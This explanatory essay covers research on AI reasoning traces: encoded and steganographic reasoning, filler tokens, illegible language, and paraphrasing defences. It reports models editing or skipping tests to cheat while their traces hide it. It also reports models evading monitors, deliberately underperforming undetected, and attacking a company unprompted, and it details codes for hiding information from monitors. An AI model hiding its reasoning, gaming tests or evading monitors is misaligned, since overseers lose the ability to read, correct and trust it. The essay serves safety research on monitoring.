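# Encoded reasoning, filler tokens and illegible language in AI reasoning traces

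## What a reasoning trace is and how it can fail its reader

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before answering, most current models write intermediate text in which they restate the problem, try a step, check it and try another. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. The companies that build these models read the traces, usually with a second model, to learn what a model is doing and to catch it when it goes wrong.

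Reading a trace only helps if the text means what it appears to mean and has something to do with the answer. Studies from 2023 and 2024 described two ways this could fail. Ordinary-looking prose might contain hidden reasoning steps, or the model might do its computation while producing meaningless tokens. From 2025 on, traces started to look wrong, with two languages in one passage, clipped shorthand, and familiar words used in unfamiliar senses.

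### Tokens, forward passes and serial steps

A model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. It produces each token by running once through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The first layer processes the text so far, each later layer does its own arithmetic on the previous layer's output, and the model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

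The network has a fixed number of layers, so within one pass it can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. For example, starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring and keeping the last two digits gives 9, 81, 61 and 21. Each value depends on the one before it, so with enough repetitions the chain needs more steps than the layers can perform. A network could memorise the answers for numbers this small, but researchers conjecture that with large numbers the steps have to be done in order. If the model writes "81" into its trace, the next pass starts at the first layer with 81 already in the input. The text therefore works as a memory that carries results from the last layer back to the first.

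Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a precise version of this for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Without a trace, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that a logic circuit of fixed depth could also solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, and T can grow with the problem even though the depth stays fixed. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains no new class of problems. The proof covers what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but not whether training would find that setting, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Shallow networks can do modular addition without a trace because it splits into parallel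 parts. On repeated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating circuits, networks without a trace needed great depth or failed, while networks with a trace succeeded above a small threshold depth.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run without passing through readable text. The upper bound is 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27B version. These are operations such as addition and multiplication, so the figures do not translate into thousands of reasoning steps. More importantly, the bound hardly grows as the text gets longer, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written trace somewhere.

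### Where traces come from

In 2023, models mostly produced reasoning traces when users asked for them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older practice of showing a chat model a few worked examples or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers could also use supervised fine-tuning, which in this case trained a model to imitate example texts that showed the working. *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) points out that developers often tuned chat models of the time both to reach correct answers and to write steps that human annotators approved of. The early worry about hidden reasoning arose because those two goals can conflict.

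Reasoning models get their traces another way, through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this method to train the experimental model R1-Zero. They rewarded only correct answers and a simple format, with the reasoning in one marked block and the answer in another. R1-Zero's traces came to mix English and Chinese. Most developers add further training, as DeepSeek did for its general-use model R1, so a purely outcome-trained trace is an extreme case. It is still a useful example because it shows what happens when training does not reward clear prose.

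### Why developers read them

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard case for reading traces. It is a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. Monitorability means how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing or about to do. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chat model's visible steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Outcome-based training treats a trace more like the network's internal activity, shaping it only through its contribution to the final answer. The trace may therefore contain things that training would have punished in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

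Their argument is stronger for hard tasks than for easy ones. On tasks that take long serial reasoning, a transformer has to put some of that reasoning into text, for the reasons above. If the gravest harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, need planning of that length, a monitor can read some of the planning. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and monitors have caught them writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. That habit is useful for monitoring, but it may not last.

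In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Reading the models' reasoning traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened, according to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, cited in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

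The strong part of the argument has weakened since 2025, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can do a much larger set of tasks without a trace, and cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Kahn reports that part of Astra uses a looped design, in which tokens go through the same block of layers several times before any text comes out. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (recorded in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). Even a modest increase in depth, or better use of the same depth, shrinks the set of tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

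A model's depth means that something must pass through the text, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can understand it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on models first learning language from human writing, so that by default they use words roughly as people do. Sheffield and colleagues allow for the possibility that later training could weaken this tendency and make a trace illegible without any change to the architecture.

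### One sum, written badly in three ways

Suppose a shop sells 17 boxes at £24 each and 13 boxes at £31 each, and someone asks a model for the total. A large current model could work this out without a trace, but the sum stands in here for a problem that needs one. Below are a good trace and three toy examples of bad ones.

| Kind of trace | What the model writes before answering "811" |
| --- | --- |
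| Plain | 17 × 24 = 408. 13 × 31 = 403. 408 + 403 = 811. |
| Encoded | Let me take this slowly. There are two kinds of box, and both deserve attention. |
| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . . . |
| Illegible | seventeen 24s perch 408, 十三 31s perch 403, fold perch perch, marrow 811 |

The encoded trace looks like empty preamble, but it contains all the working if the model has learned a code in which "slowly", as opposed to "carefully" or "calmly", stands for 408, and "attention" stands for 403. These word choices look arbitrary to anyone without the code, but the model reads the numbers back when it adds them. Roger and Greenblatt trained a chat model to do something like this with its opening sentences. The reader's only clue that something is missing is how little the visible text says, and a longer trace could hide that by including some real but irrelevant working.

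Filler tokens are meaningless tokens that take the place of a trace, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) show in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that they can still help. The model runs a forward pass for each dot, which gives it another position at which to compute. It can work out 17 × 24 at one dot and 13 × 31 at another, since neither product depends on the other, and a later pass can use both results from the network's internal values. The dots allow more calculations in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so they would not lift the limit that the network's depth sets on the repeated squaring problem, where each step needs the previous result. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) distinguishes encoded reasoning from filler by whether the particular tokens matter. Encoded tokens carry information that the model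 later uses, while filler tokens could be replaced with any others and work as well.

The illegible trace looks odd at first, but a patient reader can guess that "perch" marks a result to keep, that "fold" means add, and that 十三 is Chinese for thirteen. "Marrow" might mean "so the answer is", or it might mean nothing and have survived training because it did no harm. Reading the trace more closely will not settle which. A trace is illegible if readers struggle to understand it, whether or not the model uses the text to reach its answer.

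Published classifications do not always distinguish these. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) has categories for encoded reasoning, filler-like reasoning (which it calls internalised) and reasoning made up after the model has settled on an answer, but none for text that is simply hard to read. Its definition of encoded reasoning covers any convention that goes beyond the normal meaning of the words, so a private term like "perch" would probably count. That seems too broad for judging a threat, because disguised reasoning gets past a monitor unnoticed, whereas Davies and Bearman describe drift into non-standard text as a failure that is immediately apparent on inspection.

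### Three questions to ask of any trace

*Can a reader follow it?* This is the easiest question to answer. Davies and Bearman propose a score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Researchers first calibrate a grading model against human ratings, and the model then assigns the score. The encoded trace above would score well because the scale measures only readability.

Nobody can tell by reading a trace whether its content affects the answer, so researchers alter the trace and see how the answer changes. Liu and colleagues use three tests, each measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer falls: they remove the trace, have another model reword it, or replace it with a trace of the same length from an unrelated task. If the sum were hard enough to need a trace, removal would lower that probability in every case. Rewording "slowly" as "carefully" would destroy the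 code in the encoded version but leave the plain one unharmed. Replacing the trace should not affect a model that was using only the token positions. The rewording test is hard to interpret for illegible text, because a rewording model that cannot make sense of "perch" may drop it. A fall in accuracy could then come from the loss of a secret code or from poor rewording.

Training can give a model a reason to hide its reasoning if rewards or penalties depend on the content or style of the trace. Roger and Greenblatt expect encoded reasoning where training rewards correct answers but penalises some of the steps that lead to them. A model that can write anything in its trace without penalty gains nothing by disguising its reasoning. The evidence is in the training records, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI states that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct grading of Astra's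 trace, and readers have to take that largely on trust.

### Plain omission

A trace can pass on all three counts and still mislead. Suppose the person asking about the shop adds that their accountant gets £801, and the model writes: 17 × 24 = 408, 13 × 31 = 393, total 801. Every step is readable, the answer follows from the steps, and nobody trained the model to conceal anything. But 13 × 31 is 403, and the accountant's figure caused the error, which the trace never mentions. This failure is omission, and it can occur without encoded reasoning, filler tokens or illegible language.

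Such omissions are also common. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task and compared how often they were correct with and without a given fact about the patient. They included only cases where the model needed its trace, meaning that it was right less than 1% of the time when it had to answer at once. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences almost never appeared in the traces. The method gives a minimum rate across many answers and cannot identify which traces omitted something. Still, it rules out the explanation that the models already had their answers and wrote the traces for show.

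Omission matters here mainly because it can explain why a monitor misses misbehaviour even when the reasoning isn't encoded. OpenAI found that Astra's traces reveal less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they are shorter and leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In its tests, OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers warned about encoded reasoning and filler tokens. The traces that drew attention from 2025 on were illegible, such as R1-Zero's mix of two languages and the private vocabulary of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The strange words might carry steps that only the model can use, which would make these traces a cruder form of the predicted danger. They might equally be a by-product of training that never required readable prose. It is therefore an open question whether the earlier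 warnings described these later traces.

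## Encoded reasoning: the argument that models would hide their steps

Roger and Greenblatt set out the warning about hidden reasoning in 2023, while working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They started from steganography, which means hiding a message in something that seems not to contain one, as when criminals arrange a deal in a letter about the weather. A language model does this when it puts information into ordinary-looking text and can later read it back. In encoded reasoning, the hidden information is a step that helps the model reach a better answer, as when "slowly" stood for 408 in the shop sum.

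The definition requires both that the text look innocent and that the hidden step help. This excludes traces that leave a step out altogether, since they contain nothing that could help, and traces full of obvious gibberish, since they don't look innocent. Much of the later disagreement about whether anyone has seen encoded reasoning concerns experiments that met only one of these requirements.

### The argument

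Roger and Greenblatt thought that ordinary training might produce encoded reasoning without anyone wanting it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards correct answers.
2. Training also penalises some of the visible steps that lead to correct answers, because they make the text too long or displease the reader.
3. A model can find a private code during training.
4. Using the code gives better answers than leaving the steps out.

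The invented numbers below show how the premises combine. A correct answer earns 1 point, and writing a disfavoured step openly loses 0.3 points. The model usually needs the step to get the hard task right, but not the easy one.

| What the model does with the step | Hard task: accuracy | Hard task: average reward | Easy task: accuracy | Easy task: average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
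| Writes it openly | 90% | 0.6 | 90% | 0.6 |
| Leaves it out | 40% | 0.4 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Writes it in code | 80% | 0.8 | 90% | 0.9 |

On the hard task, using a code gets the highest reward, so training would favour a model that had one. A model without a code gets the most reward by still writing the step openly and taking the penalty. On the easy task, the model can leave the step out, which gets the same reward as using a code and is far easier to learn. The argument therefore applies only to tasks where the model needs the step, which are also the tasks where developers most want to read traces.

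It was doubtful that a model would find a code in the first place. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so the model has to produce a crude version of the code by chance before a reward can reinforce it. Roger and Greenblatt concede that encoded reasoning very rarely appears in the text that models first learn from. They also cite an experiment by Lanham and colleagues, who found that the exact phrasing of a 2023 model's traces made little difference to its answers on maths and logic problems, which suggests that the model was not using a code.

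They reply that a model trained on its own output can pick up habits that are rare in human text if those habits earn reward. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, came to play better than the people whose games it had learned from. This comparison favors their argument, because a slightly better move wins slightly more games, so training can improve play gradually, whereas half a code may earn no reward. For example, a model that writes a code word but never reads it back gets no better answers.

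### A code taught by example

No available model seemed to hide its reasoning unprompted, so Roger and Greenblatt trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to do it. They chose flattery as the behaviour it would conceal. Users introduced themselves and asked political questions, and the training examples always gave the answer that suited the user's politics.

The introductions did not state the user's politics outright. A user might write that they were born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22. To flatter this person, the model has to add 22 to 1950, recall that Richard Nixon won in 1972, and infer that the user is a conservative. GPT-3.5-Turbo could do this when it wrote out a reasoning trace, but not when it answered directly, even after training on 2,000 examples of direct answers.

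Roger and Greenblatt then replaced the trace with a code. They wrote an opening sentence for each of the 18 presidential elections the puzzle could involve, from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which the opening matched the election year and the answer came immediately after it. The opening looks like a stock phrase to a reader, but it encodes the year, so the model can do the addition before writing it and the political inference afterwards.

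Models trained this way matched users' beliefs significantly more often than models that answered directly. Any opening sentence also gives a model extra tokens, and therefore extra computation, so Roger and Greenblatt trained a control model on openings chosen at random from the same 18. It did no better than the models that answered directly, so the benefit came from the information in the choice of sentence.

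In two of the six runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately, even though the training examples showed the whole codebook. The result supports the premise that a code can help a model reach an answer it could not otherwise reach, but it is no evidence that a model would discover a code. Roger and Greenblatt invented this one and taught it through supervised fine-tuning, with no penalty on open reasoning to push the model towards it. The code was also small enough, at a little over four bits for a choice among 18 sentences, that anyone could have cracked it by comparing a few hundred answers with the users' introductions.

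"Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning" tested defences against programs written specifically to hide information in text, because trained models were weak tests of a defence. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing left an average of no more than 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text.

### What a penalty does to a trace

Developers have several reasons to penalise what a trace contains. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues listed the reasons they saw at OpenAI. A trace that users can read has to comply with the company's content rules. Long traces cost money. A monitor that catches bad intentions in a trace also seems to offer a ready-made training signal, because a developer could reward the model for not having them.

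That last temptation is strong because such monitors work well. While OpenAI was training one of its most advanced reasoning models, the model found that it could cheat on nearly all its coding tasks by quitting before the tests had finished or by raising an error that made the test program skip them. A monitor based on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60% of these cheats from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the trace.

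Baker and colleagues then tested the effect of penalizing the reasoning trace on a less advanced model. The model had to repair code until a set of failing tests passed. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this, and the researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed only with the edited tests in place. With no penalty on the trace, the model cheated more as training went on, and the cheating was plain in its trace. A GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace caught nearly every case by halfway through training.

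In a parallel run, the model was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. This model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the unpenalised one. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model considers a few sensible repairs and the files it should check, then changes a test so that it passes trivially. Baker and colleagues could see this only because they had built tasks on which a program could detect the cheating. Most real tasks have no such check, so the model would have appeared to have stopped cheating.

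The experiment shows that penalising steps can make them disappear from the visible reasoning while the behaviour continues, but it doesn't show that the model encoded them. Rewriting a test so that it always passes takes very little thought, so it belongs in the easy column of the table, where a model can leave the step out and still do the task. Baker and colleagues similarly say that more complex cheating might be much harder without reasoning about it openly. They add that enough training might produce a language that monitors can't read, but they did not observe this.

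*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports tests on tasks where the trace does help. The researchers trained small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalising specific words that would normally express the reasoning. The models largely replaced those words with other expressions and kept solving the problems by the same method. When the researchers forced a fixed substitute into the trace on one task, accuracy dropped from 98% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On another task, the model also replaced names that had never been penalised.

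Through reinforcement learning, a model can develop a substitute vocabulary without being given a codebook, which Roger and Greenblatt had not been able to show. The researchers helped by introducing the penalties in stages, after the model had already learned the task, because this made substitutes easier to find. Only one of three runs on the task with the forced substitutes produced a working set. The "monitor" in these experiments was only a list of forbidden strings, and any text that avoided them counted as hidden.

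### Slanted wording, open codes and disguise

Researchers disagree about whether substitutes of that kind count as steganography. In *NEST*, an evaluation of hidden reasoning in 34 models, Artem Karpov (2026) distinguishes steganographic reasoning from three things that researchers tend to group with it. Gaslighting is giving plausible reasons that had no part in the decision. Dog-whistling is writing readable text with a slanted tone that nudges a later decision. Ciphered reasoning is using a code without trying to hide that it is a code.

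The loan-application experiment in a 2025 paper on a training method called MONA is an example of slanted wording. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came to describe an English applicant in more negative and questioning terms. The researchers called this steganographic encoding, but under Karpov's scheme it is a dog whistle. The assessment contains no concealed text to recover, and any reader can see that it is unfriendly.

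The objection is fair, although slanted wording can still do harm. An unfriendly tone carries roughly one bit, which is enough to get a loan turned down, and a monitor that reads assessments one at a time might see nothing wrong with any of them. But the slant can be caught by comparing how the model writes about different applicants, which requires no codebreaking. A model also could not plan a long act of sabotage in a channel that holds one bit. The danger that Roger and Greenblatt described requires a channel that can carry several steps of reasoning, and evidence of slanted wording does little to show that models have one.

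The same scheme classifies Baker and colleagues' cheating model as gaslighting, because its trace discusses repairs the model will not make. It classifies the models penalised for using certain words as ciphered reasoning. The researchers who studied those models respond that reasoning is always hidden relative to some monitor, and that their monitor could not see it. That is consistent, but the monitors developers use are language models that read the whole trace, and one of those would notice a strange word in place of an ordinary one.

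Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, make nearly the same distinction. They call reasoning steganographic only if the model reasons about one topic in text that appears to be about another, and they say that to their knowledge nobody had demonstrated this before. They reserve "encoded reasoning" for undisguised codes, whereas Roger and Greenblatt use the term for disguised reasoning.

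Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration is a difficult case for any such definition. It meets their 2023 definition because the coded opening looked innocent and the model used it. But the model wrote down only one intermediate result and never had to read it back to compute another, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether a model could disguise a long calculation in which each result builds on the last.

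### Penalties that nobody intended

Experiments with deliberate penalties matter less if developers never apply such penalties to the models they release. OpenAI has committed to keeping direct pressure off the traces of its most capable reasoning models, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this commitment. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses other language models to grade each attempt, and their scores feed into the reward. The company built a system to detect training on traces, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had been reading the traces along with the answers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

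OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, where Roger and Greenblatt had written their paper. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two lines of evidence. Graders that could see the traces gave much the same rewards as graders that could not, and OpenAI's general score for monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

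The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the accident. The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader penalizes it only in those. That would be about 15 attempts per million (the review's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error). Training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the desire, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect the change. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at around 3%.

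OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. Nearly all of them used more affected samples than any released model had received, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood Research accepts this result for properties such as how confident a trace sounds, but is less sure about rare admissions, which might respond to training at a different speed. Absolute scale is also a problem, because a large company's reinforcement learning runs are so big that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more training than most published experiments on how quickly traces deteriorate.

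Anthropic also accidentally exposed traces to graders, in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. Training can put pressure on a trace even when no grader reads it. Penalties on a model's answers can affect how it reasons, and a model that learns from an earlier model's outputs may pick up that model's habits. Redwood Research thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

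A preliminary result from the UK AI Security Institute suggests another way that training could lead models to hide their reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom told open models about loopholes in a coding task, asked them not to use the loopholes, and found that reinforcement learning taught the models to use them anyway. One run included a KL penalty, which developers commonly add to keep training stable. It penalizes a model for drifting away from the text its original version would have produced. The model trained with the penalty cheated while writing a trace that did not match its actions, whereas the model trained without it cheated openly. One run of each kind is too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference, but few developers would expect a KL penalty to give a model a reason to conceal anything.

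The premise about penalties has therefore held up better than one might expect from a developer's stated policy. Like the deliberate experiments, the accidents are likely to produce a trace that stops mentioning something. Nobody has reported that the accidental grading produced a code.

### How much control models have over their traces

To mislead a monitor, a model would need some control over what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) describes CoT-Control, a benchmark that measures this control. It pairs more than 13,000 ordinary test problems with instructions about the trace, such as writing only in lower case, avoiding a keyword that the problem naturally brings up, or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability is the fraction of traces in which it complies.

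All 13 reasoning models in the test scored poorly, from 0.1% to 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, and often wrote in the trace that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Control was somewhat greater in larger models and fell the longer a model reasoned. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

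OpenAI takes this as good news, but cautions that following an instruction is only a proxy for evading a monitor to pursue the model's own goal. This caveat matters more for encoded reasoning than for deliberate evasion. A model that can't avoid a keyword on request is unlikely to devise a code mid-task because it has noticed a monitor. But Roger and Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on the model intending anything. Training could instill a code over millions of attempts, even in a model that is very bad at writing in lower case when asked.

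The low scores may also be easy to raise. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples of traces that obeyed instructions, then tested them on CoT-Control, which uses mostly different instructions. Average controllability rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Such a small amount of training probably drew out an ability the models already had. However, one fine-tuned model put "meow" between its words as asked but did no coherent reasoning.

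Nishimura-Gasparian also points to a rise across OpenAI's models, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI did not seem able to explain fully. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The claim that models lack control over their traces was fair in early 2026 but is becoming less accurate.

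### Hiding a step and using it at the same time

The benchmark tests control of wording, which is only part of what encoded reasoning requires. In separate tests, Schulz and colleagues had models hide a given message, reason in an undisguised code, and combine the two skills by disguising their reasoning. They tried to elicit each skill through examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Models learned the first two skills with all three methods.

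Models found it much harder to reason in disguise than to hide a message. With codes that would work in any text, prompting and reinforcement learning both failed. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes succeeded, but it took between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as hiding a message, and several models never learned the task within the researchers' budget. When models failed, they typically got the first few hidden values right and then guessed. Schulz and colleagues think these models worked out the early values internally and wrote them down, without using the text as a memory. They suggest the task is hard because a model must read the last hidden value, compute the next one, disguise it and write sensible prose all within one forward pass, though they did not test this.

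Karpov found a similar gap using only prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 could hide eight given digits in the first letters of its sentences every time without a monitor noticing. But when five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had to solve a hidden problem while answering an unrelated question, none succeeded on more than 11% of any type of problem, and most scores were zero. An attempt counted as a success only if the model evaded the monitor and solved a problem that it could not solve without the hidden working.

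Schulz and colleagues found one important exception, using a cover task in which the model tries different ways of packing items into a bag. It can try many combinations equally well, so its choices can carry information without spoiling the text. In this task, models learned to reason in disguise by all three methods. One large open model did so when training rewarded only the final hidden answer, although the prompt had supplied the code. An AI agent makes many similar choices in its work, such as what to name the variables in a program, so the exception may apply more widely than a packing puzzle suggests.

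Training rewards correct answers, developers sometimes penalise the steps that lead to them, and a code helps a model that has learned one. Models can also learn undisguised substitutes for forbidden words through reinforcement learning. But no experiment has yet shown a model inventing a disguised code and carrying out a long calculation in it, so this is still the weak point in Roger and Greenblatt's list, as it was in 2023. When Schulz and colleagues let a model design its own scheme for doing this and trained it with reinforcement learning, its accuracy stayed just above chance.

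### No known case in a production model

Schulz and colleagues state that, as of September 2026, nobody had caught a production model using such a code. OpenAI found no sign of one in Astra. The company infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where it doesn't need to write down steps that would alert a monitor.

A good code would be hard to notice, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. That evidence is more convincing if there is also a reason to expect no code. Schulz and colleagues give three: developers put little direct pressure on traces, models have little control over them, and reasoning in disguise is hard to learn. Accidental grading of traces has weakened the first claim, and Astra's results have weakened the second. The argument therefore depends more on the third, for which the evidence is incomplete.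 Schulz and colleagues were able to train only models below the frontier, and they tested the strongest models by prompting, the weakest of their three methods. Within each method, the models that learned to reason in disguise were the more capable ones.

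## Paraphrasing as a test and a defence

A code that depends on exact wording should stop working when the wording changes, as when "carefully" replaces "slowly" in the shop sum. Researchers test for such a code by rewording a trace and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. As a defence, a developer would reword everything the model writes before the model reads it back, so that a code could not carry results from one part of the trace to the next.

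Testing and defence make different demands on the paraphraser, the model that rewords the text. If the paraphraser damages the meaning, a test becomes misleading because accuracy drops for a reason unrelated to a code. Paraphrasing fails as a defence if it preserves so much of the original that a code survives.

### A null result from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections covering subjects such as school science, algebra word problems, logic puzzles and common misconceptions.

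Lanham and colleagues had a paraphraser reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the chat model continued the trace from the reworded opening and then answered. The paraphraser never saw the question, which made it less likely to add better reasoning of its own. The researchers did not reword whole traces, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the model would have repeated it.

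On nearly every task, accuracy hardly changed, however much of the trace the paraphraser had reworded. This is good evidence that wording was not the main reason traces helped this model, but the traces did not help it much. On the algebra problems, a trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven collections the gain was under 5 points, and on one the trace lowered accuracy. Only the algebra problems showed a large gain that a code might explain. The model could also have started a new code in the sentences it wrote after the reworded opening.

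The result is limited evidence about later models. These traces averaged four sentences, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words, which leaves far more room for a code. Reasoning models also train heavily on their own output, a kind of training that Roger and Greenblatt thought might produce a code.

### Measuring what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against their information-hiding programs in four steps:

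1. The program receives an ordinary question and a random string of bits, and gets a language model to write an answer that hides the string.
2. The paraphraser rewords the answer.
3. A decoder tries to recover the string from the reworded answer.
4. GPT-4 judges the answer's quality before and after rewording, by comparing each version with a reference answer.

Because the string is random, the decoder can't work it out from what a sensible answer would contain. The quality check rules out programs that hide a lot in terrible answers, because training would weed out a model that gave such answers. It also rules out paraphrasers that destroy the code by writing nonsense.

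In one of the simplest schemes, the model opened by claiming to be a chatbot of some age from 0 to 63. Choosing one of these 64 ages conveys 6 bits. Other schemes used invented acronyms, a choice among 16 opening sentences, or slight statistical preferences for some words over others.

Roger and Greenblatt estimated how much information survived with this formula:

C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

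C is the capacity in bits per answer, n the number of bits in the message, and f the share of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. A perfect channel would deliver all n bits. The two subtracted terms measure the uncertainty that remains after decoding, assuming that the decoded message is right with probability f and that, when it is wrong, the true message is equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1.

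Suppose half of the ages survive rewording, so that n = 6 and f = 0.5. Then C = 6 − 0.5 × log₂(2) − 0.5 × log₂(126), which is 6 − 0.5 − 3.5, or about 2.0 bits. This is about one bit less than half of 6, because the decoder cannot identify which of its readings are right. For long messages this loss hardly matters, and C is close to f × n. If the decoder is right only one time in 64, which is chance, C is zero. The formula underestimates capacity somewhat because it treats a message with a single wrong bit as completely scrambled.

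Before rewording, some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably harming quality. Rewording almost always reduced this to below 2 bits. The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters, which gives the ceiling of 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a code like the 18 opening sentences, which carries a little over four bits, would need about 1.4 kilobytes of text to convey one election year.

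Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. Their conclusion is more convincing for the short traces of 2023 than for the longer traces of reasoning models. At the ceiling of 3 bits per kilobyte, a trace of 10,000 tokens (roughly 40 kilobytes) could carry about 120 bits in total, although each hidden result would take a long time to transmit.

The ceiling also depends on several conditions, including that the paraphraser is weaker than the model it rewords, so that developers can trust it not to read a hidden message and pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword GPT-4. On maths problems, the reworded answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, but on general instructions, rewording reduced performance by 8%. Rewording added only about 5% to the price of running GPT-4, but made users wait about 50% longer.

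The developer also has to train the paraphraser after finishing the model's training, as in Roger and Greenblatt's setting, so that the model can't learn the paraphraser's weaknesses. Roger and Greenblatt left out attacks that would fail against a paraphraser trained to resist them.

Roger and Greenblatt's third condition is a penalty for suspicious-looking text, which they needed because acronyms could survive paraphrasing. In one answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo set a children's story in a town called NNOLMH, and the paraphraser kept the name, along with the 30 bits it encoded. A long message that gets through only occasionally can still carry many bits on average. If the decoder detects a 30-bit string half the time, and the paraphraser independently leaves it intact half the time, about 7.5 bits get through per answer. Roger and Greenblatt added a judge that scored how suspicious each answer looked.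 A version of the acronym program that checked its answers against this judge still got an average of 2 bits through.

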